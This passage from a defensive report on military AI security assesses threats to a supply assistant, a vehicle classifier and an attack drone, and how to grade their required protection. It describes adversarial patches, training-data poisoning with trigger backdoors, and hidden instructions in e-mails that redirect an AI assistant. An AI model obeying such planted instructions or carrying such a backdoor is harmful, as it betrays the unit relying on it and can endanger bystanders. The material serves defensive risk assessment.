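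A military can also give top protection to part of a force. The board suggested setting aside perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, protecting them against the highest tiers and keeping them separate from the rest. C's owners could do this with 50 drones, giving them their own model and their own route for updates. The force would be less flexible, because the board's scheme would bar the protected aircraft from ordinary missions.

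### The environments of A, B and C

| | A: supply assistant | B: vehicle classifier | C: attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Dishonest suppliers, criminals, foreign intelligence | Foreign intelligence; in war, any army under the drones | Enemy troops, with state laboratories behind them |
| Easiest access | An e-mail to the unit | Changing what the camera sees | Radio jamming, crashed drones |
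| Motive | Money; in a crisis, learning which units are preparing | Hiding vehicles, learning flight routes | Surviving the attack, diverting the drone, copying it |
| Opportunity | Every working day | Before and during troop movements | Every flight and every crash |
| Change from peace to battle | Moderate | Large | Very large |
| Operation to plan for | OC3, or OC4 in a crisis | OC4 | OC4, by an enemy who already has a captured drone |

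The last row is a judgement based on how much a state would probably spend on each target. A has by far the most potential attackers, because anyone with an e-mail account can try, but most of them are weak. The vendor's weights are a separate target and may attract an OC5 operation even if no attacker is interested in brake assemblies.

C has few attackers while it sits in a locked depot, although a state could be tampering with its parts. Once it flies, the enemy has physical access and an urgent motive. If a whole front came to depend on the fleet, C might become one of the few targets that justify an OC5 operation, and its owners would have to raise their estimate of the threat.

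An enemy might also attack a critical system through the systems that support it. Steve Pitcher, a Pentagon analyst, told SIGNAL that many or most critical systems are hard to attack but that support systems are more vulnerable. For example, an opponent who cannot defeat drones in the air could try to divert their replacement batteries.

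## Whether attacks on AI models work in the field

An enemy with the skill and motive to attack a model may still fail, because an attack that works in a laboratory can depend on knowledge, access or conditions that the enemy lacks. Attack feasibility is how hard an attack is to carry out under field conditions.

An attack's success rate in the laboratory can greatly overstate the risk in the field. Suppose a test finds that a patterned net hides a truck from system B, the vehicle classifier, 90% of the time. B's owners guess that there is a 50% chance the enemy knows enough about B to design the net, a 60% chance that troops lay it properly, and a 50% chance that the drone films it from a distance and angle at which the pattern works. Multiplying the four figures gives the attack a 13.5% chance of success in the field. With the £10 million loss and the other values used earlier in the Gordon-Loeb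 model, B's owners would be justified in spending about £849,000 on protection based on the laboratory figure, but only about £267,000 based on the field figure.

The enemy will try to improve those odds. If it stole a copy of B, its chance of knowing enough would rise from 50% to nearly 100%, and its chance of success would double to 27%. B's owners should therefore record each estimate separately, so that they can update one when the facts change.

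### What each attack needs

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model, or a similar one to practise on | What data the developers collect | What the assistant reads and what it may do |
| Access | The scene in front of the camera | The training data or the model file | Any text the assistant will read |
| Conditions for success | The pattern stays legible despite distance, angle, light and movement | The backdoor survives later training, and its trigger reaches the model | The model obeys the text and has permission to do the harm |
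| How defenders may notice | A person or another sensor sees the vehicle | Somebody inspects the data or stumbles on the trigger | Somebody reads the text or checks the result |

Laboratory and field results differ most for evasion attacks, because paint, weather and cameras all distort the pattern meant to fool the model. Hidden instructions show the smallest difference, since an e-mail containing them reaches the AI assistant exactly as the attacker wrote it.

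### Patterns on vehicles and clothing

In a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) put printed patterns called adversarial patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they wanted to fool. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the real footage, the patches caused errors, such as one model detecting the Jeep as two separate objects, only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). From higher up, the camera could not resolve the pattern.

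The team concluded that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances, which would rule out moving vehicles. But they tested only one vehicle, a Jeep, and the models were poorly suited to the task. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

Height is also only a rough guide, because the attack depends on how many pixels the pattern fills. A zoom lens can make a distant pattern as clear as a near one. B could therefore be as exposed when it zooms in from a kilometre away as RAND's models were at 100 feet.

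Patches have had some effect from higher up. Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents field results attributed to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The cameras viewed three cars from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. A patch on a car's roof cut the model's confidence that an object was present to 20–34% of its normal level over the street and to 21–75% over the car park. The attackers again had full knowledge of the model.

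An attack that lowers a detector's confidence doesn't always hide the target. If confidence in a truck falls from 0.9 to 0.27 but the detector draws a box around anything above 0.25, analysts will still see the truck. They will also see more false alarms than they would with a higher threshold.

In digital tests, strips placed around the car reduced confidence more than a patch on the roof did, but the roof patch generally worked better in the field. A defender who relied on the digital results would have prepared for the less effective attack. Woo and Lee suggest that the patch did better in the field because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground are easily misaligned.

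Newer tests at short range also show that distance weakens patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of patch in the physical world and reports that the detector's accuracy score recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) were more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is closer than a military drone would usually film anyone.

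Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain why patches work less well at a distance. As a patch shrinks in the image, neighbouring colours blend and the fine detail that misleads the model disappears. In work funded by the US Air Force, they built patches from larger blocks of colour that survive the blending. These patches performed better than older designs in tests using screens and life-sized cardboard figures. Distance therefore protects B less against a patch designer who plans for it.

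Attackers are also making patterns less conspicuous. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that reduce detection of people while using fixed palettes that resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage. For *VFACamou* (2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that it stayed effective as the wearer moved and the distance changed. However, their headline success rate of 93% comes from digital tests, and they designed the pattern for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, not for a drone looking straight down.

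Much of this evidence is weaker than the phrase "real-world test" suggests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, used patterns printed on 1:24 scale model cars for its real-world test. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises the usual reliance on a small set of photographs. Troops cannot adjust a pattern once they have fixed it to a truck, so testers need to know how that one pattern performs along a drone's whole flight path.

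Video gives the defender many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a model processing 30 frames per second would detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. That assumes errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If each second of video gave the model only one independent chance to detect the vehicle, the vehicle would have about a 55% chance of staying hidden for a minute.

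### How much the attacker must know

RAND also measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, using a small model that sorted tiny pictures into ten categories. The model was right 73% of the time before any attack.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
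| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the data and design secret made little difference here, because an attacker without either could still ruin the model. But that attacker could alter every pixel and practise on pictures from a very similar collection. An enemy of B would have to gather their own drone footage, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks weakened slightly when the attacker's pictures were blurrier than the defender's.

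The results of Yan and colleagues vary more. A pattern they designed against one detector hid people from seven others in 40% to 96% of digital tests. For a pattern designed against a different detector, the range was 14% to 79%. An enemy who has to guess which model B uses might get a high or a low success rate, and would not know which until the drones arrived.

Stealing the model, or picking up a crashed copy of system C, the attack drone, removes that uncertainty.

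### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

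The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

The team found that the amount of clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They gave one model between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared.

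The study did not show that anyone can plant a useful backdoor in a commercial assistant. The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is a simple behaviour they could measure without further training. A clerk using system A, the supply assistant, would notice gibberish at once. A backdoor that quietly favoured one supplier would be more useful to an attacker, but perhaps harder to plant. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model a safe assistant. Earlier experiments found that some backdoors survive, but under conditions different enough that the team calls the evidence inconclusive. In the team's own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor.

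Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page entered the data could just make the page longer. The defender can also inspect the data and the model afterwards.

For A, the difficulty of poisoning the model depends on who trains it. A supplier trying to poison the vendor's model would have to get past the vendor's filters and later training, and could not be sure which pages the vendor collects. If the supply unit fine-tuned the model on its own old orders and e-mails, the supplier could contribute poisoned text just by corresponding with the unit.

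The experiments covered language models, so the figure of 250 does not apply to B or C. Their owners should still not assume that a large training set dilutes the effect of poisoned data. A contractor who labels B's images has access that an outsider lacks and could mislabel a few hundred of them without changing the model's average score much.

### Hidden instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in an e-mail without a copy of the model or access to its training. The attacker only needs to know roughly what the assistant reads, and a supplier to A's unit already knows that. Testers can reproduce the attack faithfully by sending the same text to the same system.

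An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to work at least once over many attempts. Suppose testers find that only one hidden instruction in 200 works on A. If an attacker sends 300 e-mails with different wording, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one works is about 78%. If the clerk then catches nine wrong drafts out of ten, the probability that at least one bad order gets through is still about 14%. Limiting how many e-mails A accepts from one sender would help by reducing the number of attempts.

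A measured attack success rate applies only to the model, tools and attack texts in the test. If the vendor replaces the model, or the unit lets A read a new kind of document, the old figure may be far too high or too low. A's owners should measure the rate on A itself, let testers adapt the attack texts to its defences, and report the chance of success over many attempts as well as in a single attempt.

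Even a very low rate does not settle how much protection A needs, because the harm still depends on A's permissions.

### The search for general defences

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences against whole classes of attack. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's view at the start of the programme that effective defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks.

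DARPA's GARD programme produced a shared testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images for studying physical patches, and deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise on. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's *GARD* summary describes existing defences as effective only against particular attacks. It presents ways to build and test better ones but does not claim a general solution. A later DARPA programme, SABER, deals with testing AI systems for battlefield use.

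The European Defence Agency similarly found in 2025 that no single defence covers every vulnerability. It recommended combining several, though some reduce a model's ordinary performance. A defence may also fail outside the laboratory. In the physical tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a method that had done well on digital images did worse than many others because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image.

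Zhang and colleagues tried keeping spare models in reserve, so that the defender could switch if an enemy stole the one in use. With a fixed amount of data, this lowered accuracy under attack by an outsider. A single model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models that each had a third of the data kept only 10 to 12%. If C's owners split the fleet between two models, each would need enough data.

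Defenders have a better chance once they know about a specific attack, because they can train the model on examples of it. In a simulation of radar images, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a model's accuracy score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. The hard part is noticing the attack, which for B would take regular checks of unflagged video.

### Cheaper ways to deceive a machine

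An enemy can often fool a model without studying it. RAND tested software that recognises speakers against a tailored attack and against crude changes to the recording that required no knowledge of the model. The software normally identified the speaker 82% of the time. This fell to 70% under the tailored attack, 56% when static was added, and 32% when the sampling rate was lowered. Cutting the sampling rate by 10% was enough to harm the software's performance significantly without a listener noticing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tailored attack, which originally targeted transcription software.

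Woo and Lee's digital tests on aerial images had a similar result. The detector scored 56 out of 100 on untouched images and 6 when the car had an optimised patch on its roof. A random patch of the same kind lowered the score to 20. Almost three-quarters of the damage therefore came from covering part of the car with an unfamiliar pattern, which any soldier could do with a painted sheet. Simulated bad weather alone lowered the score to 34.

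Ordinary camouflage may be better at disguising a vehicle's type than at hiding the vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 pictures of real military vehicles under branches, nets and multispectral covers, which are designed to hide heat as well as colour. The vehicles mostly stayed visible, but similar types were hard to tell apart. However, most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, where a vehicle is easy to find. From the air, a net could hide it altogether.

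| Method | Effect on B | Effect on C | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and branches | Hides a vehicle or disguises its type | The operator may not find the target | Training on covered vehicles; heat or radar sensors |
| Smoke | Hides vehicles, but shows that something is there | The tracker may lose its target | Another sensor; a safe response when the target disappears |
| Decoys | Wastes analysts' time on false alarms | Wastes drones on worthless targets | Comparing several sensors; checking a target's movement |
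| Jamming | Stops video reaching the station | Cuts the operator's link | Resistant radios; on-board tracking |

RAND's study did not test decoys, a serious gap because false alarms also do harm. If B reports a field of plywood lorries, analysts have less time for real ones and may start to ignore B. Making B robust to adversarial patches would not help, because B would be correctly reporting things that look like lorries.

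A defence against one kind of attack is poor value when the enemy has a cheaper way to achieve the same result. Suppose a tailored pattern hides a truck from B 30% of the time and an ordinary net does so 50% of the time. Spending £200,000 to reduce the pattern's success rate to 5% would change nothing, because the enemy would already be using the net. The owners would do better to buy a heat sensor that works against both.

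The answer changes when the tailored attack achieves something the cheap method cannot. Smoke can make C lose track of a lorry, but the enemy cannot use it to direct C somewhere else. A pattern or backdoor that steered C towards a bus would be far more valuable to an enemy, even if it worked less often. A patterned lorry may also draw less suspicion than smoke, which is obvious to anyone watching. A special defence becomes more worthwhile after the owners have dealt with nets and jamming, because the enemy then has fewer easy options.

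Using several sensors helps only if the software combines their data well. Zhang and colleagues point to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software discarded the pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. A majority vote among the sensors could also have failed, because two of the three did not identify her correctly.

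Computer intrusion is another cheap alternative, since an intruder who can edit B's video feed does not need a patterned net. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that conventional attacks on an AI system's software are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, if the attacker can get in. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

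### RAND's judgement four years on

In 2022 RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. That conclusion was reasonable for the case RAND examined, a stationary or moving target under distant surveillance by several kinds of sensor. The team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples. Yan and colleagues' tests on people in varied poses give some support to that suspicion, since four earlier methods fooled the same detector only 3% to 43% of the time.

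The judgement fits C less well. RAND considered surveillance from 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometres away, but C flies right up to its target, and a pattern too small to matter at 100 metres may fill the camera's view in the last seconds. C also has no second sensor, and no human reviewer once jamming cuts the link. RAND assumed that an enemy would struggle to learn the model's details, but a captured drone could supply them.

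The study also predates the spread of assistants like A. It did not examine hidden instructions or the poisoning of language models, so its reassuring findings do not apply to either. Even within its subject, the study warned that attacks on speech software were maturing quickly. Laboratory attacks through the air already succeeded 70 to 100% of the time, although with the speaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room.

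There is still little independent evidence from realistic military conditions. In August 2026, *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), still listed adversarial testing among the things to establish in 2026 and 2027. Armies may have better results that they keep secret, so the public record could understate what a capable enemy can do.

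### Which attacks deserve weight

| | Most weight | Some weight | Least weight for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supply assistant | Hidden instructions in e-mails; ordinary intrusion | Poisoned orders or e-mails, if the unit fine-tunes the model on them | Poisoning the vendor's model to target this unit |
| B: vehicle classifier | Nets, decoys and ordinary intrusion | Backdoors planted by someone with access to the training data; patterns designed with a stolen model | Patterns designed by an enemy who has to guess the model |
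| C: attack drone | Jamming, smoke and decoys; tampered updates | Patterns designed with a captured drone | Poisoning by an outsider with no access to the training data or suppliers |

These weights reflect both how feasible an attack is and how much it would help an enemy. A backdoor in B is harder to arrange than a net, but it could hide every marked vehicle for months, so it deserves attention even though nobody has publicly measured how well one would work in the field. The owners' main defense is to control who may change the data and labels, which also protects against ordinary mistakes.

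The middle entry for C could move up quickly. If the owners find that a pattern diverts the tracker during the drone's final approach, they should treat such patterns as a leading threat, because the drone may then hit a bystander and nobody can stop it. They can test this fairly cheaply by giving testers a full copy of the model and flying unarmed drones at their own patterned vehicles, in different weather and from different directions.

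## Turning the factors into a required level

The British discussion card has no rule for combining its three factors. The American Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) combines four scores into a single number from 0 to 5, the Cyber Survivability Risk Category. The category acts as a required level because it determines how much protection the contract for a new weapon should specify.

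By 2015, Pentagon testers were finding the same serious weaknesses in almost every weapon system they examined, usually too late to fix them cheaply. The programmes had only been required to follow enough security rules to obtain an authorisation. Pitcher and Andress (2021) argue in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems* that a system that follows 90% of those rules is not necessarily more survivable than one that follows 70%, because it depends on which rules reduce the biggest risks to the mission.

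The Joint Staff made "cyber survivability" a performance requirement so that security would compete for time and money on the same terms as a weapon's speed or range. The term means the ability to prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to cyber attacks that could affect the mission. The first edition of the method appeared in January 2017. By the third, in July 2022, the staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents.

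### The four scores

The sponsor, the office that asks for a new system, first scores it on four scales.

| Score | Mission type | Adversary threat tier | Cyber dependency | Impact of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Strategic: nuclear weapons, space systems | Extreme: Russia's SVR | Extreme: probably useless without full network support | Catastrophic: the mission fails, probably with friendly losses |
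| 4 | Operational: command and control, main combat systems | Advanced: Russia's GRU, China's APT-41 group | High: works to a limited extent on a poor connection | Severe: some objectives missed, troops endangered |
| 3 | Tactical: weapons for contested areas | Moderate: well-resourced state hackers | Moderate: works well on a poor connection | Moderate: the mission takes more time or resources |
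| 2 | Support: logistics, systems for permissive areas | Limited: some planning, some custom tools | Low: works for long periods without a network | Limited: little effect on the mission |
| 1 | Organisational: finance, health, recreation | Nascent: amateurs using known weaknesses | Very low: needs no outside connection in use | Negligible |
| 0 | – | – | None: no electronics at all | – |

The descriptions of mission type and threat tier come from *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a briefing on the 2022 edition. The descriptions of dependency and impact come from Pitcher and Andress, who proposed them for that edition, so the final wording may differ.

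Mission type describes the most demanding mission the sponsor intends for the system. Types 3 and 4 cover systems that forces need before and during the first 72 hours, presumably of a conflict, and type 2 covers systems they need later. The scale captures part of intended use but not how much authority the system has to act on its own, so a program that suggests targets and a gun that fires by itself could have the same mission type.

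The threat tiers are on a different scale from the Defense Science Board's six tiers and RAND's five classes, so the numbers do not match. The Joint Staff tells sponsors to estimate the "most likely, greatest risk". That phrase does not settle the dispute over whether to plan for the most likely opponent or the most capable one, who may not be the same.

Cyber dependency combines how connected a system is, how much an adversary knows about its technology, and how much the system relies on computers to move, shoot and communicate.

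Impact measures what a successful attack would do to the commander's mission. The proposed descriptions mention danger to friendly forces but not to civilians. Suppose system C, the attack drone, kills a bystander and the operator then sends a second drone that hits the right target. The impact score could be low because the mission still succeeded. Sponsors can still count the bystander's death, because the Joint Staff also tells them to consider national security more broadly and any violation of the law.

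The fifth step combines the scores. In the Joint Staff's sample entry for a requirements document, a system that scores 3 for mission type, 4 for threat, 4 for dependency and 3 for impact is in category 4.

### What each category requires

The category tells the sponsor roughly how many of ten "Cyber Survivability Attributes" to write into the requirements. The attributes fall into four groups:

| Group | Attributes |
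|---|---|
| Prevent | 1. Control access<br>2. Reduce the system's cyber detectability<br>3. Secure transmissions and communications<br>4. Protect information from exploitation<br>5. Partition the system and keep critical functions working<br>6. Minimise and harden attack surfaces |
| Mitigate | 7. Record the system's normal state, monitor it and detect anomalies<br>8. Manage performance under attack and enable cyber defence |
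| Recover | 9. Recover system capabilities |
| Adapt | 10. Actively manage the system's configuration as threats change |

A higher category calls for more attributes and stronger versions of them:

| Category | Attributes in all | Prevent | Mitigate | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: low | 1–3 | 1–3 | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
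| 2: moderate | 2–5 | 1–3 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 | Probably none |
| 3: high | 5–7 | 2–4 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 |
| 4: very high | 6–9 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5: extreme | 9–10 | 5–6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For C, partitioning would mean an attacker who got into the camera software could not reach the flight controls. Recovery would mean technicians could reload a trusted copy of the tracking model between flights, within the number of hours the sponsor sets. In the lowest categories, owners may simply replace a compromised device.

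The Joint Staff considers the tenth attribute the most critical. Every system enters service with some known weaknesses, and attackers keep improving. Programmes often take one to three years to design, fund and test an improvement, which may be fast enough against a new missile but not against a new hacking technique. The attribute therefore requires a standing process that can return the system to the level its category requires within one mission cycle.

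These attributes cover trained models unevenly. The fourth forbids unauthorised changes to data during development as well as in use, so it applies to an intruder who poisons a training set. The tenth calls for an inventory of hardware, software and firmware, but does not mention training data or weights. System B, the vehicle classifier, could have all ten attributes and still miss a truck hidden by a patterned net, because the enemy can use the net without accessing or altering B.

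### Three ways to combine the scores

The Joint Staff suggests three methods for getting from four scores to one category and lets sponsors mix them.

Under the high-water mark rule, the highest score becomes the category. NIST applies the same rule to grades for confidentiality, integrity and availability to get a single level for a whole system. CNSSI 1253 keeps those three grades separate, but the Joint Staff permits a high-water mark for its own category.

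The balanced scorecard starts from the mission. Engineers list the functions essential to the mission and the information each function needs, then work out how to reduce the risk to each function to an acceptable level. Different parts of a system can end up with different levels of protection. C's tracking and steering might need the strongest protection available, while its battery monitor could need much less, provided an attacker could not reach the steering through it. This method takes more work than reading off the highest number, and someone still has to turn the results into one category.

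Expert polling uses the Delphi method, which RAND developed. Experts fill in questionnaires, see information and opinions from the rest of the group, and answer again. They can account for how the factors affect one another, which a formula based on the highest score cannot. But another panel might reach a different answer, and experts who will have to pay for the protection from their own budgets have a reason to score low.

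The methods do not always agree. In an example from Pitcher, the high-water mark gives category 4, while experts give 3 or 4. The gap can be much wider. The Joint Staff's guide contains these cases:

| Case | Mission, threat, dependency, impact | Category in the guide | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample requirements entry | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Strategic system | 5, 5, 2, 4 | Could be 5 | 5 |
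| Self-driving surveillance vehicle | 4, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Organisational support system | 1, 1, 4, 1 | Could be 1 | 4 |
| Any system with no cyber dependency | Dependency 0, others any | 0 | Highest of the other scores |

The support system matters little, faces weak attackers and would do negligible harm if it failed, but it depends heavily on computers. The Joint Staff suggests that commercial products and good practice could be enough. The high-water mark would put the system in category 4, with six to nine attributes instead of one to three.

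The last row shows a related problem with a high-water mark, which uses only the highest score and so cannot let a 0 override the others. The Joint Staff lets a dependency score of 0 override everything else because nobody can hack a device with no electronics, however important it is.

The high-water mark rule makes sense for confidentiality, integrity and availability because losing any one of them is harmful by itself. Threat and impact work differently because risk requires both a likely attack and a serious loss. A skilled attacker can do little harm through a system whose failure hardly matters, and a vital system is in little danger if nobody is both able and willing to attack it. Yet under the rule, a high score for either factor is enough to raise the high-water mark.

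The self-driving vehicle shows how this can distort a requirement. It would patrol Latin American cities to collect intelligence on drug cartels, which the fictional sponsor put in threat tier 2. The high-water mark made the vehicle category 4, so the sponsor inserted the standard text for that category, which requires the vehicle to survive attackers such as Russia's GRU. The cartels' limited capabilities affected the result only because the sponsor used them to justify an impact score of 4 instead of 5, although that score is supposed to measure harm.

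High-water marks do have advantages. Anyone can check the result quickly, and a sponsor cannot cancel out one high score with three low ones. The rule also guards against complacency about support systems. But if an attacker could use a support system to reach something critical, the sponsor should give it a higher impact score. Judgement would then also put it in a higher category, because its scores would no longer be 1, 1, 4, 1.

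### Why almost every AI system ends up near the top

The Joint Staff asks sponsors to check for AI, machine learning or autonomous functions that would "by themselves drive a high Cyber Dependency Level". "High" is the name of level 4. On the scale Pitcher and Andress proposed, AI that responds automatically is an example of level 5, and AI that does not is an example of level 4.

If sponsors follow those examples and use the high-water mark, no AI system can fall below category 4. A chatbot that books squash courts on an army base would get the same category as a command-and-control system. Only two of the six categories would remain for AI, so they would be of very little use in identifying which systems need the most protection.

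Suppose a force has 500 AI systems, of which 450 are office tools like the squash chatbot and 50 matter in combat. If the office tools are placed in category 1 by judgement, with two attributes each, they need 900 attributes in total. Under the high-water mark, they need at least six each, or 2,700 in total. The extra 1,800 are more than four times the 400 that the combat systems would need at eight each. Unless the force can hire many more specialists, much of the work on those extra attributes will come at the expense of the combat systems.

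The label also takes effect early. Sponsors usually cannot score dependency until they have compared possible designs, but the Joint Staff makes an exception for AI and unmanned systems. A sponsor who requests "AI" in an early document could therefore raise the category before anyone has decided what the AI will do.

The dependency scale is also hard to apply to C. Its descriptions mostly concern connectivity, and C is designed to keep working without its radio link, which suggests a score of 2 or 3. But the examples for level 5 include automated AI and unmanned systems that no human can take over, and C fits both once jamming cuts the link. A score of 5 is defensible because C cannot steer without its software, although the on-board tracking that protects C from jamming then does not lower its score.

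A more useful question would be what a unit loses if the AI stops or gives wrong answers. System A, the supply assistant, would then score about 2, because clerks can still order by hand. System B would score higher. A system's use of AI would be a reason to ask this question, but would not by itself determine the score.

### Grading A, B and C

The dependency scores below use the proposed scale unchanged, so AI is rated 4 or 5. The other scores come from the earlier assessments of each system's use, consequences and attackers.

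| | A: supply assistant | B: vehicle classifier | C: attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission type | 2: logistics | 3: tactical surveillance | 3: tactical weapon |
| Threat tier | 3: criminals, and state hackers in a crisis | 4: foreign intelligence | 4: state laboratories with a captured drone |
| Dependency | 4: AI that drafts | 4: AI that flags | 5: AI that steers |
| Impact | 3: vehicles off the road for weeks | 4: a hidden column endangers troops | 5: losing the fleet could mean losing the position |
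| **Category by high-water mark** | **4** | **4** | **5** |
| Attributes | 6–9 | 6–9 | 9–10 |
| **Category by judgement** | **2** | **4, or 3 with extra checks** | **5** |
| Attributes | 2–5 | 6–9, or 5–7 | 9–10 |

The two rules give C the same category. Its score for mission type is only 3, but its other three scores make a lower category unlikely.

They differ most for A. Only its dependency score reaches 4, and that score comes from the use of AI. The impact score leaves out the clerk's check, but the sponsor can count that check when choosing the category, and it is a good reason to go down to 2. Someone who expects tired clerks to miss bad orders could reasonably choose 3. A sponsor who chose 2 would have to acknowledge in writing that it is below A's threat tier.

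If the unit later let A, the supply assistant, submit orders by itself, A's AI would be responding automatically and its dependency score would rise to 5. The high-water mark would then put A in the same category as the attack drone. An assessor using judgement would also raise A, probably to 3, or to 4 if it could order something more dangerous than brakes.

B belongs in category 4 as long as its analysts see only flagged frames. If they also regularly checked unflagged frames, category 3 would be reasonable. The high-water mark would still be 4, because B's threat, dependency and impact scores are all 4. Its owners would have paid for better security, but the contract would require just as much of B itself.

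### Arithmetic with ranks

The scores are ordinal, meaning that they show which level is higher but not by how much. An attacker in tier 4 is more capable than one in tier 2, but not necessarily twice as capable. Averaging the scores is therefore hard to justify, even though the averages of 3 for A, 3.75 for B and 4.25 for C put them in a sensible order.

Which system has the higher average can therefore depend on the choice of labels. If one system scores 3, 4, 4 and 3, and another scores 5, 1, 2 and 5, the first averages 3.5 and the second 3.25, so the first seems to need more protection. If the top level is labeled 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels doesn't change, but the second system's average rises to 5.75 while the first's stays at 3.5. Multiplying the scores has the same weakness, since the first system's product stays at 144 while the second's rises from 50 to 200.

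The high-water mark avoids this problem because relabelling every scale in the same way does not change which score is highest. But it assumes that a 4 on one scale is as serious as a 4 on another. The Joint Staff offers no evidence that this holds for dependence on a network and an attack by the GRU. If advisory AI had been at level 3 on the dependency scale, A's category would have been 3.

The scales have changed. The 2017 edition had only four levels, and Davidson, Pitcher and Correia, in *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems*, show command-and-control systems at mission type 3. Those systems are now at 4, below a new top level for strategic systems. Under the high-water mark, a command-and-control system whose other scores were all 3 would have moved from category 3 to category 4 without any change to the system or its attackers.

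The Joint Staff replies that "the process is more important than exactness", and Pitcher likewise advises, "Scrutinize, but don't agonize!" Understanding the risk and deciding what the system must be able to withstand matter more than the precise number.

That is a good answer when the methods differ by one category, since nobody can measure a state's hacking ability or the value of a mission precisely enough to separate a weak 4 from a strong 3. It is a poor answer when they differ by three, because the category affects how many attributes go into the contract and which attackers its standard text describes, and indicates how strictly contractors must protect sensitive data under CMMC. A sponsor could treat the high-water mark as advisory and explain in writing any judgement that falls more than one category below it. For A, a few lines about the clerk and the paper forms would be enough.

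### Choosing controls without a category

DoD's AI tailoring guide of July 2025 instead helps users tailor a standard set of controls, which means adding, removing or adjusting controls to suit one system. It links AI-specific threats to the stages of a system's life and recommends controls for each, drawing on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. Users then decide which controls are appropriate and feasible.

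This suits AI better than the ten attributes do. A's owners could focus on what the assistant reads and is allowed to do, while B's could focus on who is allowed to change the training data. The model may also inherit protection from its infrastructure, so A's owners would not need to duplicate every control their cloud provider already supplies.

However, the result is a set of controls, not a required level. DoD lets each of its organisations set its own risk tolerance within department-wide policy, so two units could follow the guidance and still protect identical copies of B quite differently. That may be reasonable if one unit uses B to count lorries on a training range and the other uses it to watch a disputed border. It is harder to justify if the units differ only in how much risk their commanders will accept.

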